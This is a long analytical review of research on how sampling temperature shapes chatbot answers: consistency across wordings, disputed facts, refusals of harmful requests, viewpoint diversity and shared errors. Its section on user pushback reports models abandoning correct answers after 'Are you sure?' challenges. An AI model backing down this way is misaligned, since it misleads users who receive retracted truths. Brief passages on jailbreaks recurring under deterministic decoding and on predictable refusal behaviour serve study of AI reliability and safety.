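Tan and colleagues' test can record a self-consistent error even when the model would sometimes give the right answer. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.1 at T = 1 and a single wrong answer has 0.9. At T = 0.5, the probability of the right answer falls to about 0.012, and there is an 83% chance that none of 15 samples contains it. The test would then usually record a self-consistent error, although one user in ten would get the right answer at T = 1. The researchers don't establish the cause of these errors, but suggest that they may come from common misconceptions in the training text or biases from later training.

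It is harder to establish how many errors are of this kind. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that process mortgage applications, gave models two versions of the documents for each question. Gemini was 10.7 times as likely to get the second version wrong if it had got the first wrong. The ratio was 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and 3.0 for Mistral. *MortarBench* attributes the overwhelming majority of errors to consistent false beliefs.

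These ratios do not support such a strong conclusion, because they can arise simply from some questions being harder than others. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of error on a tenth of the questions and a 1% chance on the rest, with every error due to luck. It would be about 12 times as likely to get the second version of a question wrong after getting the first wrong as after getting it right. The results show that errors are concentrated in certain questions, but not whether the model usually gets those questions wrong.

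Reasoning may make a model more likely to repeat the same learned error. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same models and collected almost 75,000 answers. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. When errors concentrate on one answer, that answer is more likely to become more common than the right one, and lowering the temperature then makes it more common still. Reasoning also reduced the number of problems where differences between samples could change the result, so changing the temperature could help or harm accuracy on fewer problems.

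### Predicting the effect on the Ukraine questions

None of these experiments changed the temperature on questions about the war in Ukraine. The 2025 audit by Alyukov and colleagues might seem to allow a prediction, since Gemini supported a false claim in 13.5% of its answers and two runs disagreed on 17% of the 13 questions. But very different patterns of error could produce those figures:

| Invented pattern across 13 questions | False answers at the normal setting | Disagreement between two runs | False answers if each question always got its most common answer |
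|---|---|---|---|
| Five questions false 35% of the time, eight never | 13.5% | 17.5% | 0% |
| Two questions false 55% of the time, nine false 7.5% of the time, two never | 13.7% | 17.2% | 15.4% |

In the first row, removing the randomness would eliminate every false answer. In the second, it would eliminate false answers to nine questions but give everyone a false answer to the other two, and the total number of false answers would rise slightly. Both rows assume that sampling causes all the variation, although Gemini's search results may have differed too.

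To tell these patterns apart, an auditor needs to know the rate of false answers on each question, especially whether it is above or below half. The 2025 audit asked each chatbot every question eight times. If Gemini got a question wrong 55% of the time, about a quarter of such sets of eight would still contain mostly correct answers, and an auditor could mistake the question for one that a lower temperature would fix.

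## Testing consistency on moral, political and safety-related questions

An auditor normally repeats a question word for word in a fresh conversation. Ordinary users phrase the question differently, ask for short or long answers, and argue when they dislike the reply. They also ask about morals and politics, where a model's answers to exam questions and trivia are poor predictors of its behaviour. Seven studies test conditions closer to ordinary use, and six of them varied the temperature.

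### The same moral question in different words

*SaGE* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024) compared the effects of wording and randomness on answers to 500 questions that call for a moral opinion. The questions came from a collection that includes the question of when it is worth fighting a losing battle. The researchers asked a language model each question five times in identical words and then in five different wordings, and repeated both tests at different temperatures.

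The researchers measured agreement by counting shared words and with their own score, also called SaGE. For this score, a language model first reduces each answer to a rule of thumb, such as that people should give money to the poor. Software then compares the meanings of the rules, much as in the bird flu audit, and gives a higher score the more similar they are. The score matched human judgements of whether answers agreed only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.59 (1 would be a perfect match), but counting shared words did worse.

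Bonagiri and colleagues found that answers to identically worded questions agreed more at lower temperatures, but that temperature hardly affected agreement across different wordings of a question. They conclude that consistency is a property of the model and does not depend on temperature. The first result contradicts that as a general claim, but the second weakens the case for reducing randomness, because two users rarely type the same sentence.

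A new wording is a new input with its own probabilities, and lowering the temperature sharpens each set separately. Suppose a model calls a certain lie wrong with probability 0.7 under one wording, 0.6 under a second and 0.4 under a third. These are the chances that two answers agree:

| Wordings compared | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wording, asked twice | 0.58 | 0.74 | 1 |
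| First and second (same favourite answer) | 0.54 | 0.63 | 1 |
| First and third (opposite favourites) | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Average of the two mixed pairs | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In this example, the gain for one mixed pair exactly cancels the loss for the other. With a real question, the model's most likely answer is probably the same for most rewordings, so agreement should rise at least a little as the temperature falls. The flat result suggests that the most likely answer often changed with the wording. Alternatively, some rewordings may have changed the question itself, since a language model wrote them and nobody checked them all.

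Wording may matter less for factual questions. Pan and colleagues tested whether models give every verified account of a disputed fact, using two versions of their questions, one naming the subject and one describing it through clues. Eight leading models gave complete answers to both versions about equally often, with an average difference of 0.65 percentage points. These averages don't show whether a model gave the same answer to both versions of a question, so two users who word a question differently could still get different answers.

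Bonagiri and colleagues also tested whether more consistent models are more truthful, using 817 questions about common misconceptions. Falcon 7B was the most consistent of nine open-weight models but answered only 34% of the questions correctly, while the less consistent Mistral 7B answered 57% correctly. The test compared models rather than temperatures, and the models are old, but the questions are similar to ones about a widely circulated false story.

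Giving GPT-3.5 a rule of thumb to follow raised its SaGE score from 0.44 to 0.55. Some of that gain comes from the scoring method, because SaGE compares rules of thumb and will rise when the prompt supplies one.

### When the user pushes back

A chatbot may abandon a correct answer when the user challenges it. In *Ask Again, Then Fail*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2023) challenged correct answers from ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5), Google's PaLM 2 and the open-weight Vicuna 13B. For yes-or-no questions that need several facts, they asked "Are you sure?". For puzzles about coin flips, they said they disagreed and told the model to think again. For arithmetic, they suggested a wrong answer.

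The researchers ran each test at a temperature of zero (0.0001 for Vicuna), at a middle setting between 0.4 and 0.7, and at 1. The table shows how much of its accuracy each model lost. At zero, for instance, ChatGPT answered 61.6% of the yes-or-no questions correctly before the challenge and 18.6% after it, a relative loss of 70%.

| Model and challenge | Lowest temperature | Middle setting | T = 1 |
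|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, "Are you sure?" | 70% | 67% | 70% |
| ChatGPT, disagreement | 88% | 91% | 83% |
| ChatGPT, wrong suggestion | 67% | 79% | 73% |
| PaLM 2, "Are you sure?" | 61% | 6% | 28% |
| PaLM 2, disagreement | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| PaLM 2, wrong suggestion | 92% | 24% | 89% |
| Vicuna, "Are you sure?" | 31% | 43% | 48% |
| Vicuna, disagreement | 98% | 91% | 91% |
| Vicuna, wrong suggestion | 86% | 77% | 72% |

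The lowest temperature gave the smallest loss in three of the nine rows and the largest in four. If temperature made no difference, the lowest setting would still give the smallest loss in about three rows by chance. Xie and colleagues found no clear pattern either. The losses in two of PaLM 2's rows vary so much between settings that something other than temperature probably interfered, such as replies in a format that the scoring software misread.

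If the most likely continuation after "Are you sure?" is an apology and a new answer, a temperature of zero makes the model back down every time. Someone who believes that the Bucha massacre was staged could get a correct answer, object, and receive a retraction. Everyone else who objected in the same words could receive one too.

Repeated challenges reduced accuracy further. When the researchers used all three challenges in a row at the middle setting, PaLM 2 lost 37% of its accuracy on mathematics after the first, 81% after the second and 97% after the third.

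These models are several generations old, and newer ones may change their answers less often when challenged. The questions were objective puzzles, so abandoning the original answer was always an error. On a question of values, the user may have made a good argument, and a changed answer could be reasonable. But an audit of answers about settled facts needs at least one follow-up that disputes the answer, because a chatbot that is right every time in a fresh conversation can still abandon the correct answer when a user pushes back.

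### Values in long answers

A long answer to a question of values can mention every consideration and still favour one by putting it first. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) used that order to measure a model's preferences. They tested ten open-weight models with fewer than ten billion parameters each on 1,360 everyday dilemmas and 63 questions about public matters such as crime, health and automation. One dilemma is whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food. One public question is how important it is for gun owners without children to tell visitors with children that there are guns in the house.

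The researchers asked each model to give a fixed number of arguments, starting with the values it preferred most. GPT-4o then used a list of 301 values to label those expressed in each argument. If privacy first appeared in the second of ten arguments, for example, its position in that answer was 0.2. The researchers averaged these positions over the answers to rank the model's values. Nair and Wang sampled ten long answers to each question at a temperature of 0.9 and compared the resulting rankings.

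The rankings agreed better for everyday dilemmas than for public questions, and Nair and Wang infer that models are steadier on everyday morals than on broader social issues. But the difference could also come from the number of questions. An average over 1,360 dilemmas is less sensitive to chance than an average over 63 questions, so the dilemma ranking would look steadier even if single answers varied equally. Comparing the 63 public questions with 63 randomly chosen dilemmas would show whether the number of questions explains the difference.

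The study used only one temperature, so its results can't show whether a lower one would help. It did find that rankings vary with the length of the answer, a source of variation that temperature doesn't affect. Rankings from answers with ten and twenty arguments matched each other better than either matched rankings from answers with five. Rankings from a simple choice between two actions also matched those from the long answers poorly. The training that turns a raw model into a chat model made repeated answers of the same length more alike, but did not reliably make answers of different lengths more alike.

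Even with no randomness, a user who wants a quick opinion on gun safety may therefore see different priorities from one who asks for a full discussion. The longer answer may mention other values at stake that the short one leaves out.

### Disputed facts and suspicious coincidences

For facts on which sources differ, the most direct evidence is still Pan and colleagues' test, where removing the randomness barely changed the results. That finding may not extend to sensitive subjects. Many of the test's 1,094 questions ask for harmless details, such as a video game's release date, the price of a phone, or whether 78 or 80 New Zealand MPs voted for a marriage bill at its first reading, although about two-fifths concern news and public information. Reviewers also removed harmful allegations and objectionable content, so the set probably leaves out many disputed claims.

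The death toll of the 1918 flu, which one account puts at 50 million and another at more than 100 million, is one of the closest matches to a casualty count. Thirty of the 32 models gave both figures, but none gave both vote counts for the marriage bill. Models seem to report uncertainty well when it is well known, and the uncertainty about casualties in a recent war may not be.

The instructions also helped, because Pan and colleagues told every model to list all the values it could recall and to note that sources disagree. Few users ask for that, so a public chatbot may give a single figure more often than the models did in this test, whatever its temperature.

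Disinformation also works by inventing a causal link between two real events. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of inference with two made-up stories. In one, emails between your boss and a coworker surge the day before you learn you have lost a promotion. In the other, the families of three construction-company owners stay at the same guesthouse, and all three companies later raise their prices. Models and people rated how strongly the events were connected, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (a great deal), with 4 meaning uncertain.

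People gave an average rating of 4.3. Nine models averaged 5.4 at a temperature of 1, and GPT-5.2 averaged 6.2. The researchers also ran seven models at temperatures of 0.5 and 1.5, and five of them gave higher ratings than people at all three temperatures. They then tested four models on eight more stories at the normal setting, and the average ratings were also above 4.

There was little randomness for a lower temperature to remove. GPT-5.2's average rating had a standard error of 0.03 over 100 replies, so single ratings typically differed from it by only about 0.3 points (0.03 × √100). A model that gives a rating of about 6 nearly every time will still do so at a temperature of zero. Changing the evidence had a much larger effect. GPT-5.2's average fell to 2.6 when the order of events counted against a connection and rose to 7.0 when the stories included direct proof.

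These ratings can't be checked against a correct answer. Mai and colleagues treat 4 as the neutral rating, but it is reasonable to suspect the three owners of fixing their prices. The results are a reason for caution on questions such as whether two events in a war are linked, especially early on, when evidence is thin. They apply less well to established conspiracy theories, because a model's training text may already include fact-checks of them.

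### Answers drawn from one-sided sources

A chatbot with web search can also pick up a slant from the pages it reads. Salari, Amamou and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, using about 1,100 scientific articles on COVID-19 treatments. Roughly a tenth of the articles promoted treatments that health regulators did not support, such as hydroxychloroquine, and the rest followed international health standards.

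The researchers used statistics on word combinations to find articles that typified opposing positions, and wrote 12 questions on topics such as hydroxychloroquine, ivermectin and openness in research. They gave four models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2.5) articles from one side at a time and generated answers at five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. They then used software to measure how closely the answers resembled the articles in meaning and in vocabulary.

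The answers generally resembled the articles least at a temperature of 0.1, and Salari and colleagues conclude that very low randomness suppresses the transfer of ideology. The effect was tiny, so it is a weak argument for low temperatures. For Qwen2.5, whose answers resembled the articles most, similarity in meaning stayed between 0.85 and 0.864 at every temperature. Answers that drew on articles were also about 4% longer at 0.9 than at 0.1, which may have given them more room to repeat material. The wording of the prompt had a much larger effect than temperature.

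The score is a doubtful measure of bias. In the comparison of the four models, the prompt described an ideology and included an instruction to reflect it, so a low score means the model followed that instruction less closely. Similarity is also a poor indicator of which side an answer took, because an article recommending hydroxychloroquine and an answer warning against it share much of their vocabulary.

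The study did not score whether the answers were true. It mixes questions of fact, such as whether a drug works against COVID-19, with questions that are partly about values, such as how far to trust the authorities that assess it. Similarity scores can't show whether a lower temperature makes sound advice more likely when the search results are bad, which a patient would want to know.

### Whether the chatbot answers at all

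A chatbot may answer one user's request and refuse the same request from another. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model replied to every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Another language model classified each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

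For about a quarter of the requests, the 20 replies did not all receive the same label. Among the five replies to each request at a single temperature, labels differed for about 8% of requests at temperature 0 and 19% at temperature 1. Often, some replies were refusals and others were hedged. When Larsen counted partial compliance as either a refusal or full compliance, the overall share of requests with differing labels fell to between 11% and 18%.

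Lower temperature clearly made these decisions steadier, a better result than most of the other studies found. Some variation remained at temperature zero, probably partly because of rounding differences. Llama 3.1 8B produced identical text in all five runs for 73% of requests, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 18%.

The judge caused some of the rest. It ran at a temperature of 1 and sometimes gave different labels to identical replies. Qwen's label changed at temperature zero on 81 requests, and at least nine of those changes were due only to the judge. Any audit that uses a language model to grade answers can have this problem, and grading a few identical replies several times would reveal it.

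Larsen recommends low temperatures where safety is critical, but that helps only if the model's usual decision is right. In these tests, full compliance was rarest at a temperature of 1, although Larsen suspects that some of those replies were just less coherent.

Decisions were least consistent where the rule is unclear, as with requests for copyrighted text. They were most consistent on self-harm, though the test included only 15 requests about it. Clear training on a subject may therefore matter more than the sampling settings.

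With Llama 3.1 8B, one reply at a temperature of 0 matched the majority of five replies for 99% of requests, compared with 90% at a temperature of 1. A company that runs safety tests at 0 but deploys the model at 1 will therefore see less variation than its users do.

All the requests were harmful, so the figures don't show how often a chatbot refuses a legitimate question. For someone who urgently needs to know whether two medicines are safe together, an occasional refusal could do as much harm as an occasional wrong answer.

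### The missing experiment

None of these seven studies lowered the temperature of a deployed chatbot on questions about disinformation and scored whether the answers were true.

| Study | Kind of question | Changed the temperature | Scored truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonagiri and colleagues (moral questions) | Values | Yes | No |
| Xie and colleagues | Settled facts, in puzzles and exams | Yes | Yes |
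| Nair and Wang | Values | No | No |
| Pan and colleagues | Facts on which sources differ, mostly harmless | Yes | Yes |
| Mai and colleagues | Uncertain links between invented events | Yes | No |
| Salari and colleagues | Medical facts mixed with values | Yes | No |
| Larsen | Harmful requests | Yes | No |

The two studies that varied the temperature and scored answers for truthfulness found no reliable benefit from lowering it. But neither focused on settled facts about which false stories circulate, where supporters of lower temperatures have the most reason to expect a gain.

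The missing experiment would be fairly easy to design. A company could take the 28 questions from the 2023 Ukraine audit, collect five wordings of each from real users, and ask every wording 30 times at the normal temperature and 30 times at a low one. All 8,400 answers would be based on the same saved web pages. In half of the conversations, the company could send a second message disputing the answer.

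Thirty runs would show the most likely answer for each wording, except where the leading answers are about equally likely. The company could then count how many false answers the lower temperature removed, how many it made the chatbot give every time, and how often the outcome depended on the wording or on the user's objection.

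## Counting the variety and the warning signs that are lost

An experiment that counts only false answers would miss other effects of a lower temperature. As replies become more alike, less common views can disappear, the same mistake can reach everyone who asks, and it gets harder to tell how uncertain an answer is.

### Who hears the less common views

Suppose a million people ask a chatbot whether Ukraine should give up territory in return for peace. At T = 1, the chatbot argues against the idea in 60% of its replies, accepts it in return for security guarantees in 30%, and leaves it to a Ukrainian referendum in 10%. If the opening token settles which position a reply takes, the settings divide the users like this:

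| Setting | Against | For, with guarantees | Referendum | Effective number of positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 600,000 | 300,000 | 100,000 | 2.5 |
| T = 0.5 | 782,600 | 195,700 | 21,700 | 1.8 |
| Greedy decoding | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is a common measure of variety, the exponential of the Shannon entropy:

N = exp(−sum_i p_i ln p_i)

Here p_i is the share of replies that take position i. Three equally common positions give N = 3, and a single position gives N = 1.

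Even the milder setting, T = 0.5, shrinks the audience for the rarest view (the referendum position) by 78% and for the guarantees position by 35%, while the audience for the most common position grows.

However, individual users benefit little from the variety at T = 1. Each normally reads one reply, so 600,000 of them never learn from the chatbot that the other two positions exist. The variety is spread across the public, so it helps mainly when people compare answers or argue with one another.

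A chatbot could instead put all three positions into every reply. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, give names to both approaches. A model is "distributionally pluralistic" if its answers are spread in the same proportions as those of a chosen population. It is "Overton-pluralistic" if it presents every reasonable answer, which it can do in a single reply. (The Overton window is a term from political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.)

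Ordinary chat training already pushes models towards answers that include several views. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) put 434 short questions on controversial topics to two versions of Llama 2, a small and now old model from Meta, asking each question five times. The version without chat training mostly answered yes or no, while the chat version mostly presented both sides. The chat version's five replies to a question also agreed with one another much more often, and its replies were about eleven times as long as the other version's.

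The researchers then used 50 other open-ended questions to look for useful material that the raw model produced and the chat model left out. They found little, because most of the missing material was unhelpful. But GPT-4 judged both what was missing and what was helpful, so a view it undervalued would not have counted as a loss. The controversial questions also had only two sides, which are easier to cover fully than three or four.

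If every reply sets out the defensible views, greedy decoding loses little variety, since everyone gets all of them. But this requires a long reply, and someone who asks for one sentence, or for the name of a party to vote for, will get only one view. Under greedy decoding, everyone who typed the same question would also see the same view first, and Nair and Wang treated the order of a model's arguments as a sign of which values it favours.

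### Checking an answer that lists several views

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes two simple ratios for judging such an answer:

coverage = (views in the answer that people hold) / (all views that people hold)

validity = (views in the answer that people hold) / (all views in the answer)

If people hold four positions on the territory question, and an answer gives two of them plus one that nobody holds, its coverage is 2/4 and its validity 2/3. Coverage alone would not penalise a chatbot for including invented positions. An auditor also has to merge paraphrases, or the same view could count twice.

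Both ratios depend on who drew up the list of views. A list from a survey in Kyiv would differ from one drawn up in Moscow or Washington, so an answer could score well on one and badly on another.

*POW* (2025), an audit of the political positions that language models will argue for, found that most of the models it tested failed or refused to present authoritarian views of the left or right, or views that combine free markets with social liberalism. Leaving out the authoritarian views may be deliberate, but leaving out the free-market, socially liberal ones is harder to defend because plenty of voters hold them. An answer that claims to list all sides can therefore omit the same views every time, at any temperature.

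Adding views also has drawbacks. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out that including one group's perspective may lower another group's approval of the answer, and that longer answers are harder to read. Models can seemingly be trained to present several perspectives, since *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to teach this to even a single small model.

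### Whether answers should mirror public opinion

Sampling would be easier to defend if the spread of a model's answers matched the spread of human opinion. Sorensen and colleagues argue that AI systems should reflect human diversity because it is a valuable feature of societies and exposure to different ideas improves deliberation. They object to training that fits a model to the average preference, since it treats disagreement between people as noise. They also cite evidence that results become less fair when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. For example, if every employer used the same faulty hiring software, an applicant wrongly rejected by one would probably be rejected elsewhere too.

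One reply is that the answer to a factual question should not depend on chance. If 10% of a population believed the false claim that Ukraine staged the Bucha massacre, a model that mirrored this population would repeat the claim to one user in ten. Lake and colleagues make the same point about mathematics, where a good model gives the correct answer rather than a range of wrong ones.

Sorensen and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that a model matched to public opinion would repeat harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and that randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control. They also distinguish correct answers, which someone can conclusively verify or nearly everyone accepts, from reasonable ones, which have the support of suggestive evidence or of "significant swaths of the population".

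That last phrase creates a problem for subjects with heavy propaganda. A large share of a country can support a refuted story, which would make it "reasonable" under the definition as written. The definition allows for extra restrictions from above, and a chatbot that answers questions about a war would need one that ranks conclusive evidence above popularity.

Even on pure questions of values, random sampling is a weak safeguard. The 60%, 30% and 10% in the example come from the model's training, not from a poll, so sampling preserves proportions that nobody chose. It is also unclear whose opinions a chatbot with users worldwide should reflect. Setting out the views in one answer is better wherever the format allows it. Where it doesn't, sampling at least prevents every user from getting only the view that training happened to favour.

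### One error for everyone

On questions of fact, reducing randomness can turn scattered errors into shared ones. Suppose a million people ask a question that a chatbot answers falsely 30% of the time. About 300,000 of them will be misinformed, give or take a thousand. If the chatbot instead gives everyone the same answer, either all of them will be misinformed or none will.

When the shared answer is true, the 300,000 people who would otherwise have received the false answer are better off and nobody is worse off. When it is false, the 700,000 who would otherwise have received the true answer are worse off and nobody is better off. In the simplest case, the true answer has a 70% probability and is the most likely one, so greedy decoding picks it. But greedy decoding can miss the majority answer, as in the example where "There is no evidence" split the denials between two openings.

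If the shared answer is false on 30% of many such questions, the two approaches mislead the same number of people on average, but the harm may differ. Pharmacies might cope if 300,000 people hear that a certain drug prevents bird flu, but if a million hear it, the drug could run out for patients who need it. Shared errors are worse when the damage grows faster than the number of people misled.

Errors are also harder for users to notice when everyone gets the same false answer, because asking again seems to confirm it. With scattered errors, two people who ask the question have a 42% chance of getting conflicting answers (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), and three people have a 63% chance that at least one answer differs. A single user can make the same comparison by asking again. A conflict gives users a reason to look the answer up, though it doesn't show which answer is right.

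The shared error is much easier for a professional tester to find. One run reveals it, whereas an error that appears 30% of the time takes nine runs for a 95% chance of being seen. If the company then cuts that error rate to 1%, a tester needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the error again, while a fixed answer to one exact wording still takes only one run to check. If a journalist publishes a screenshot of a fixed answer, readers can reproduce it, so the company can't dismiss it as a fluke.

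Joshi and colleagues note that determinism also helps attackers, because a prompt that gets round a model's safety training once will do so every time.

Which effect matters more depends on whether anyone tests the chatbot's answers. Journalists and researchers will probably check what it says about Bucha or the date of a presidential election. Far fewer will check what it says about which documents voters need in one county, and the only sign of an error there may be that two neighbours got conflicting answers.

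### What a single run conceals

Under greedy decoding, a model that assigns 51% probability to "No" and 49% to "Yes" outputs "No", as does one that assigns 99% to "No" and 1% to "Yes". The two answers look equally confident to the reader. The token probabilities would show the difference, but the APIs of several leading models no longer provide them.

Joshi and colleagues argue against deterministic output mainly because they see a language model as a spread of possible answers, so that a single fixed answer hides most of what is worth knowing about it. They want developers to aim for steady meaning and steady proportions, and to keep a third kind of stability, exact repetition, for special purposes. With steady proportions, a chatbot that affirms a rumour in 5% of replies on a quiet Sunday also affirms it in 5% on a busy Monday.

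None of the three implies accuracy, since a chatbot that is wrong in 30% of its replies every day still has steady proportions.

In one experiment, open-weight models classified reviews and Reddit comments from Australia, India and Britain by sentiment and sarcasm. Each prompt included four or eight worked examples. Most models scored 8 to 22 percentage points lower with one greedy reply than with the majority vote of 16 sampled replies.

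This supports randomness less than it appears to, because it compares one reply with 16, and most chatbot users get only one. By the paper's arithmetic, if each sampled reply has a 60% chance of being right, a vote of nine is right 73% of the time, but a single reply is right only 60% of the time. The paper also labels its chart of accuracy against the number of samples a "placeholder", so the figures are best treated as provisional.

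The argument about safety is stronger in principle. If a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful reply, there is about a 15% chance that at least one of 16 sampled replies is harmful, while a test under greedy decoding may never show one. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with a table of values they describe as simulated. In it, Llama 3.1 8B gives harmful replies to 6% of attack prompts under greedy decoding, but gives at least one harmful reply in eight samples for 32% of them.

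Most of that gap could come from counting eight replies per prompt instead of one. If every prompt carried the same risk, 32% over eight replies would mean 4.7% per reply, slightly less than the 6% under greedy decoding. If the risk were concentrated in a few prompts, the average rate per reply would be higher. The comparison shows what a persistent attacker could achieve, but not whether one sampled reply is more dangerous than one greedy reply.

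Testing a chatbot at temperature zero can hide rare bad replies if the company then serves users at temperature 1, as Larsen's refusal tests showed on a small scale. If the company also serves users at zero, it mostly stops producing those replies, at least for the wordings it tested.

Sampled tests are still useful to a company that serves greedy answers, because its users won't stick to the tested wording. Suppose a false reply has a 40% chance under one wording but isn't the most likely reply. Greedy decoding would never produce it, but a tester who sampled 20 replies would almost certainly see it. A slight rewording could make it the most likely reply. Joshi and colleagues use the term "brittle success" for a related case, in which the greedy reply is right but fewer than 30% of sampled replies are. An ordinary accuracy test scores that answer the same as one the model gets right every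 time.

### The case for replies that repeat exactly

Engineers have good reason to want a chatbot to repeat its answers exactly. After each change to the chatbot's software, they rerun a stored set of questions and look for answers that have changed. If the set has 1,000 questions and 2% of the answers change by chance, each rerun raises about 20 false alarms, and engineers can easily miss a real fault that affects five questions. With exact repetition, any change in an answer must come from a change in the system.

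Auditors have a similar need. If a voter complains that a chatbot gave a false polling date, an investigator will want to reproduce the reply and find out where the date came from. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that deterministic modes are indispensable for debugging and regression tests, and valuable for some scientific audits, but they object to making them the default for everyone.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a company can make each reply exactly repeatable without giving everyone the same reply. It could draw a new random seed for each conversation and store it with the model version, the hidden instructions and any retrieved web pages. The temperature could stay at T = 1, so users would still get varied answers, and an investigator could replay any of them. Exact replay requires the repeatable arithmetic that Thinking Machines Lab and others have built,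 which is slower.

### How much variety there is to lose

All these costs assume that a model's answers vary at normal settings. Often they hardly do. Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, gave three open-weight models 490 cue words and asked for the first words that came to mind. They repeated each request 100 times at four temperatures, and compared the results with answers from 100 people. The table gives the average number of different first answers per cue:

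| Model | T = 0.3 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 14.5 | 24.6 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 6.8 | 16.5 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

The people averaged 38.4. For "beach", they gave 30 different answers, and 47% of the people answered "sand". At a temperature of 1, Qwen's output was "sand" all 100 times.

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 removed four-fifths of the variety in Mistral's answers but barely changed Qwen's, which had almost no variety to begin with. Under the temperature formula, changing the temperature has little effect when a model strongly favours one answer. If that answer has a probability of 99.9% at temperature 1 and a single rival has the rest, raising the temperature to 2 only lowers the favourite to about 97%. Qwen was the largest of the three models, and the researchers suspect that size matters, but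 the models also differ in their training, so comparing only three of them can't show whether it does.

Raising the temperature didn't reproduce the variety of human answers either. The researchers scored how typical each answer was of what people say. People's answers averaged 1.67, while Mistral's average fell from 1.62 at T = 0.3 to 0.63 at T = 2. Mistral came close to the human number of different answers partly by choosing words that people rarely or never choose.

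A company can't reliably get around this by telling a model how to spread its answers, for instance by giving each of three positions a third of the time. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* that models can't follow such instructions reliably. In one test, a model had to guard four servers by inspecting one per request, each with equal probability, so that an attacker could not predict its choice. Over 1,024 separate requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C 70% of the time and server D about 0.1% of the time. An attacker who noticed this and attacked server D would succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% if the model had inspected all four equally often at random.

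The researchers tested Qwen3 models on simple tasks, such as picking a digit from 0 to 9 at random, using temperatures from 0 to 2 and a wide range of top-p and top-k values. None of these settings made the results match the requested proportions. Temperatures up to 10 didn't either, and the model often failed to put its answer in the required format.

Training seems to be a large part of the cause. When Qwen3 8B had to name a digit without reasoning first, it put 66% of the probability on a single one. Before chat training, the same model gave each digit between 5% and 14%. When researchers supplied a random number, leading models could use it to make choices in the right proportions. A company that wants a fixed mix of answers should therefore let ordinary software make the draw and tell the model the result.

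### Similar answers from different chatbots

A user who distrusts one chatbot can ask another, but that helps less if different models give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 replies per model and request at T = 1. They used software to score how similar the replies were in meaning, where 1 is the highest possible score. In 79% of cases, one model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Similarity between replies from different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth.

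The researchers also tried a temperature of 2 with min-p, a cut-off that adapts to the model's confidence. About 61% of pairs still scored above 0.8. This result does not isolate the effect of temperature, because min-p removes some of the unlikely tokens that a high temperature would otherwise let through.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues later challenged the meaning of these scores in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). The original study's reference point was pairs of replies to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. They instead measured pairs of replies that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and 20% to 32% of these also scored above 0.8. Two replies can therefore score as similar because they answer the same request in a similar style. Some effect remained, since the original study's pairs passed 0.8 two to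 three times as often. But neither study collected human replies for comparison, so nobody knows how much more uniform the models are than people.

The count of distinct ideas is more informative than the similarity scores. In 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, 80.5% of the replies compared time to a river. The models also compared time to a sculptor, a pickpocket, a weaver and more than 30 other things, but much of this variety came from some models offering several metaphors in one reply. Among replies that gave only one metaphor, the effective number of ideas was just 1.86.

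Lowering the temperature reduces variety most when, as here, there is one dominant answer and a long tail of rare ones. Sampling at T = 1 still occasionally produces a rare answer, while greedy decoding would tend to give everyone the dominant one, the river. The long tail also means that users can get the alternatives by asking for them, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made replies more diverse.

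Narrowing is harmless in metaphors, but policy answers narrow in a similar way. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked raw and trained versions of eight families of open-weight models for the best solution to the climate crisis. They used 64 wordings, often with a request to answer in one sentence, and sampled 50 replies to each at a temperature of 1. Training made the models much more likely to name renewable energy and less likely to name social and political change, alternative economic systems or nuclear power. Newer commercial models named nuclear power again but mostly omitted the other two.

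Renewable energy reportedly became almost 50 times more likely to appear, but this figure refers to odds, so it overstates the change in probability. For a topic that appeared in 10% of the raw model's replies, odds about 45 times higher would mean 83%, an eightfold rise. The direction of the change is still clear, and a second test on poverty and homelessness showed the same kind of narrowing. Universal basic income and retraining appeared more often, while landlord and pension reform appeared less often.

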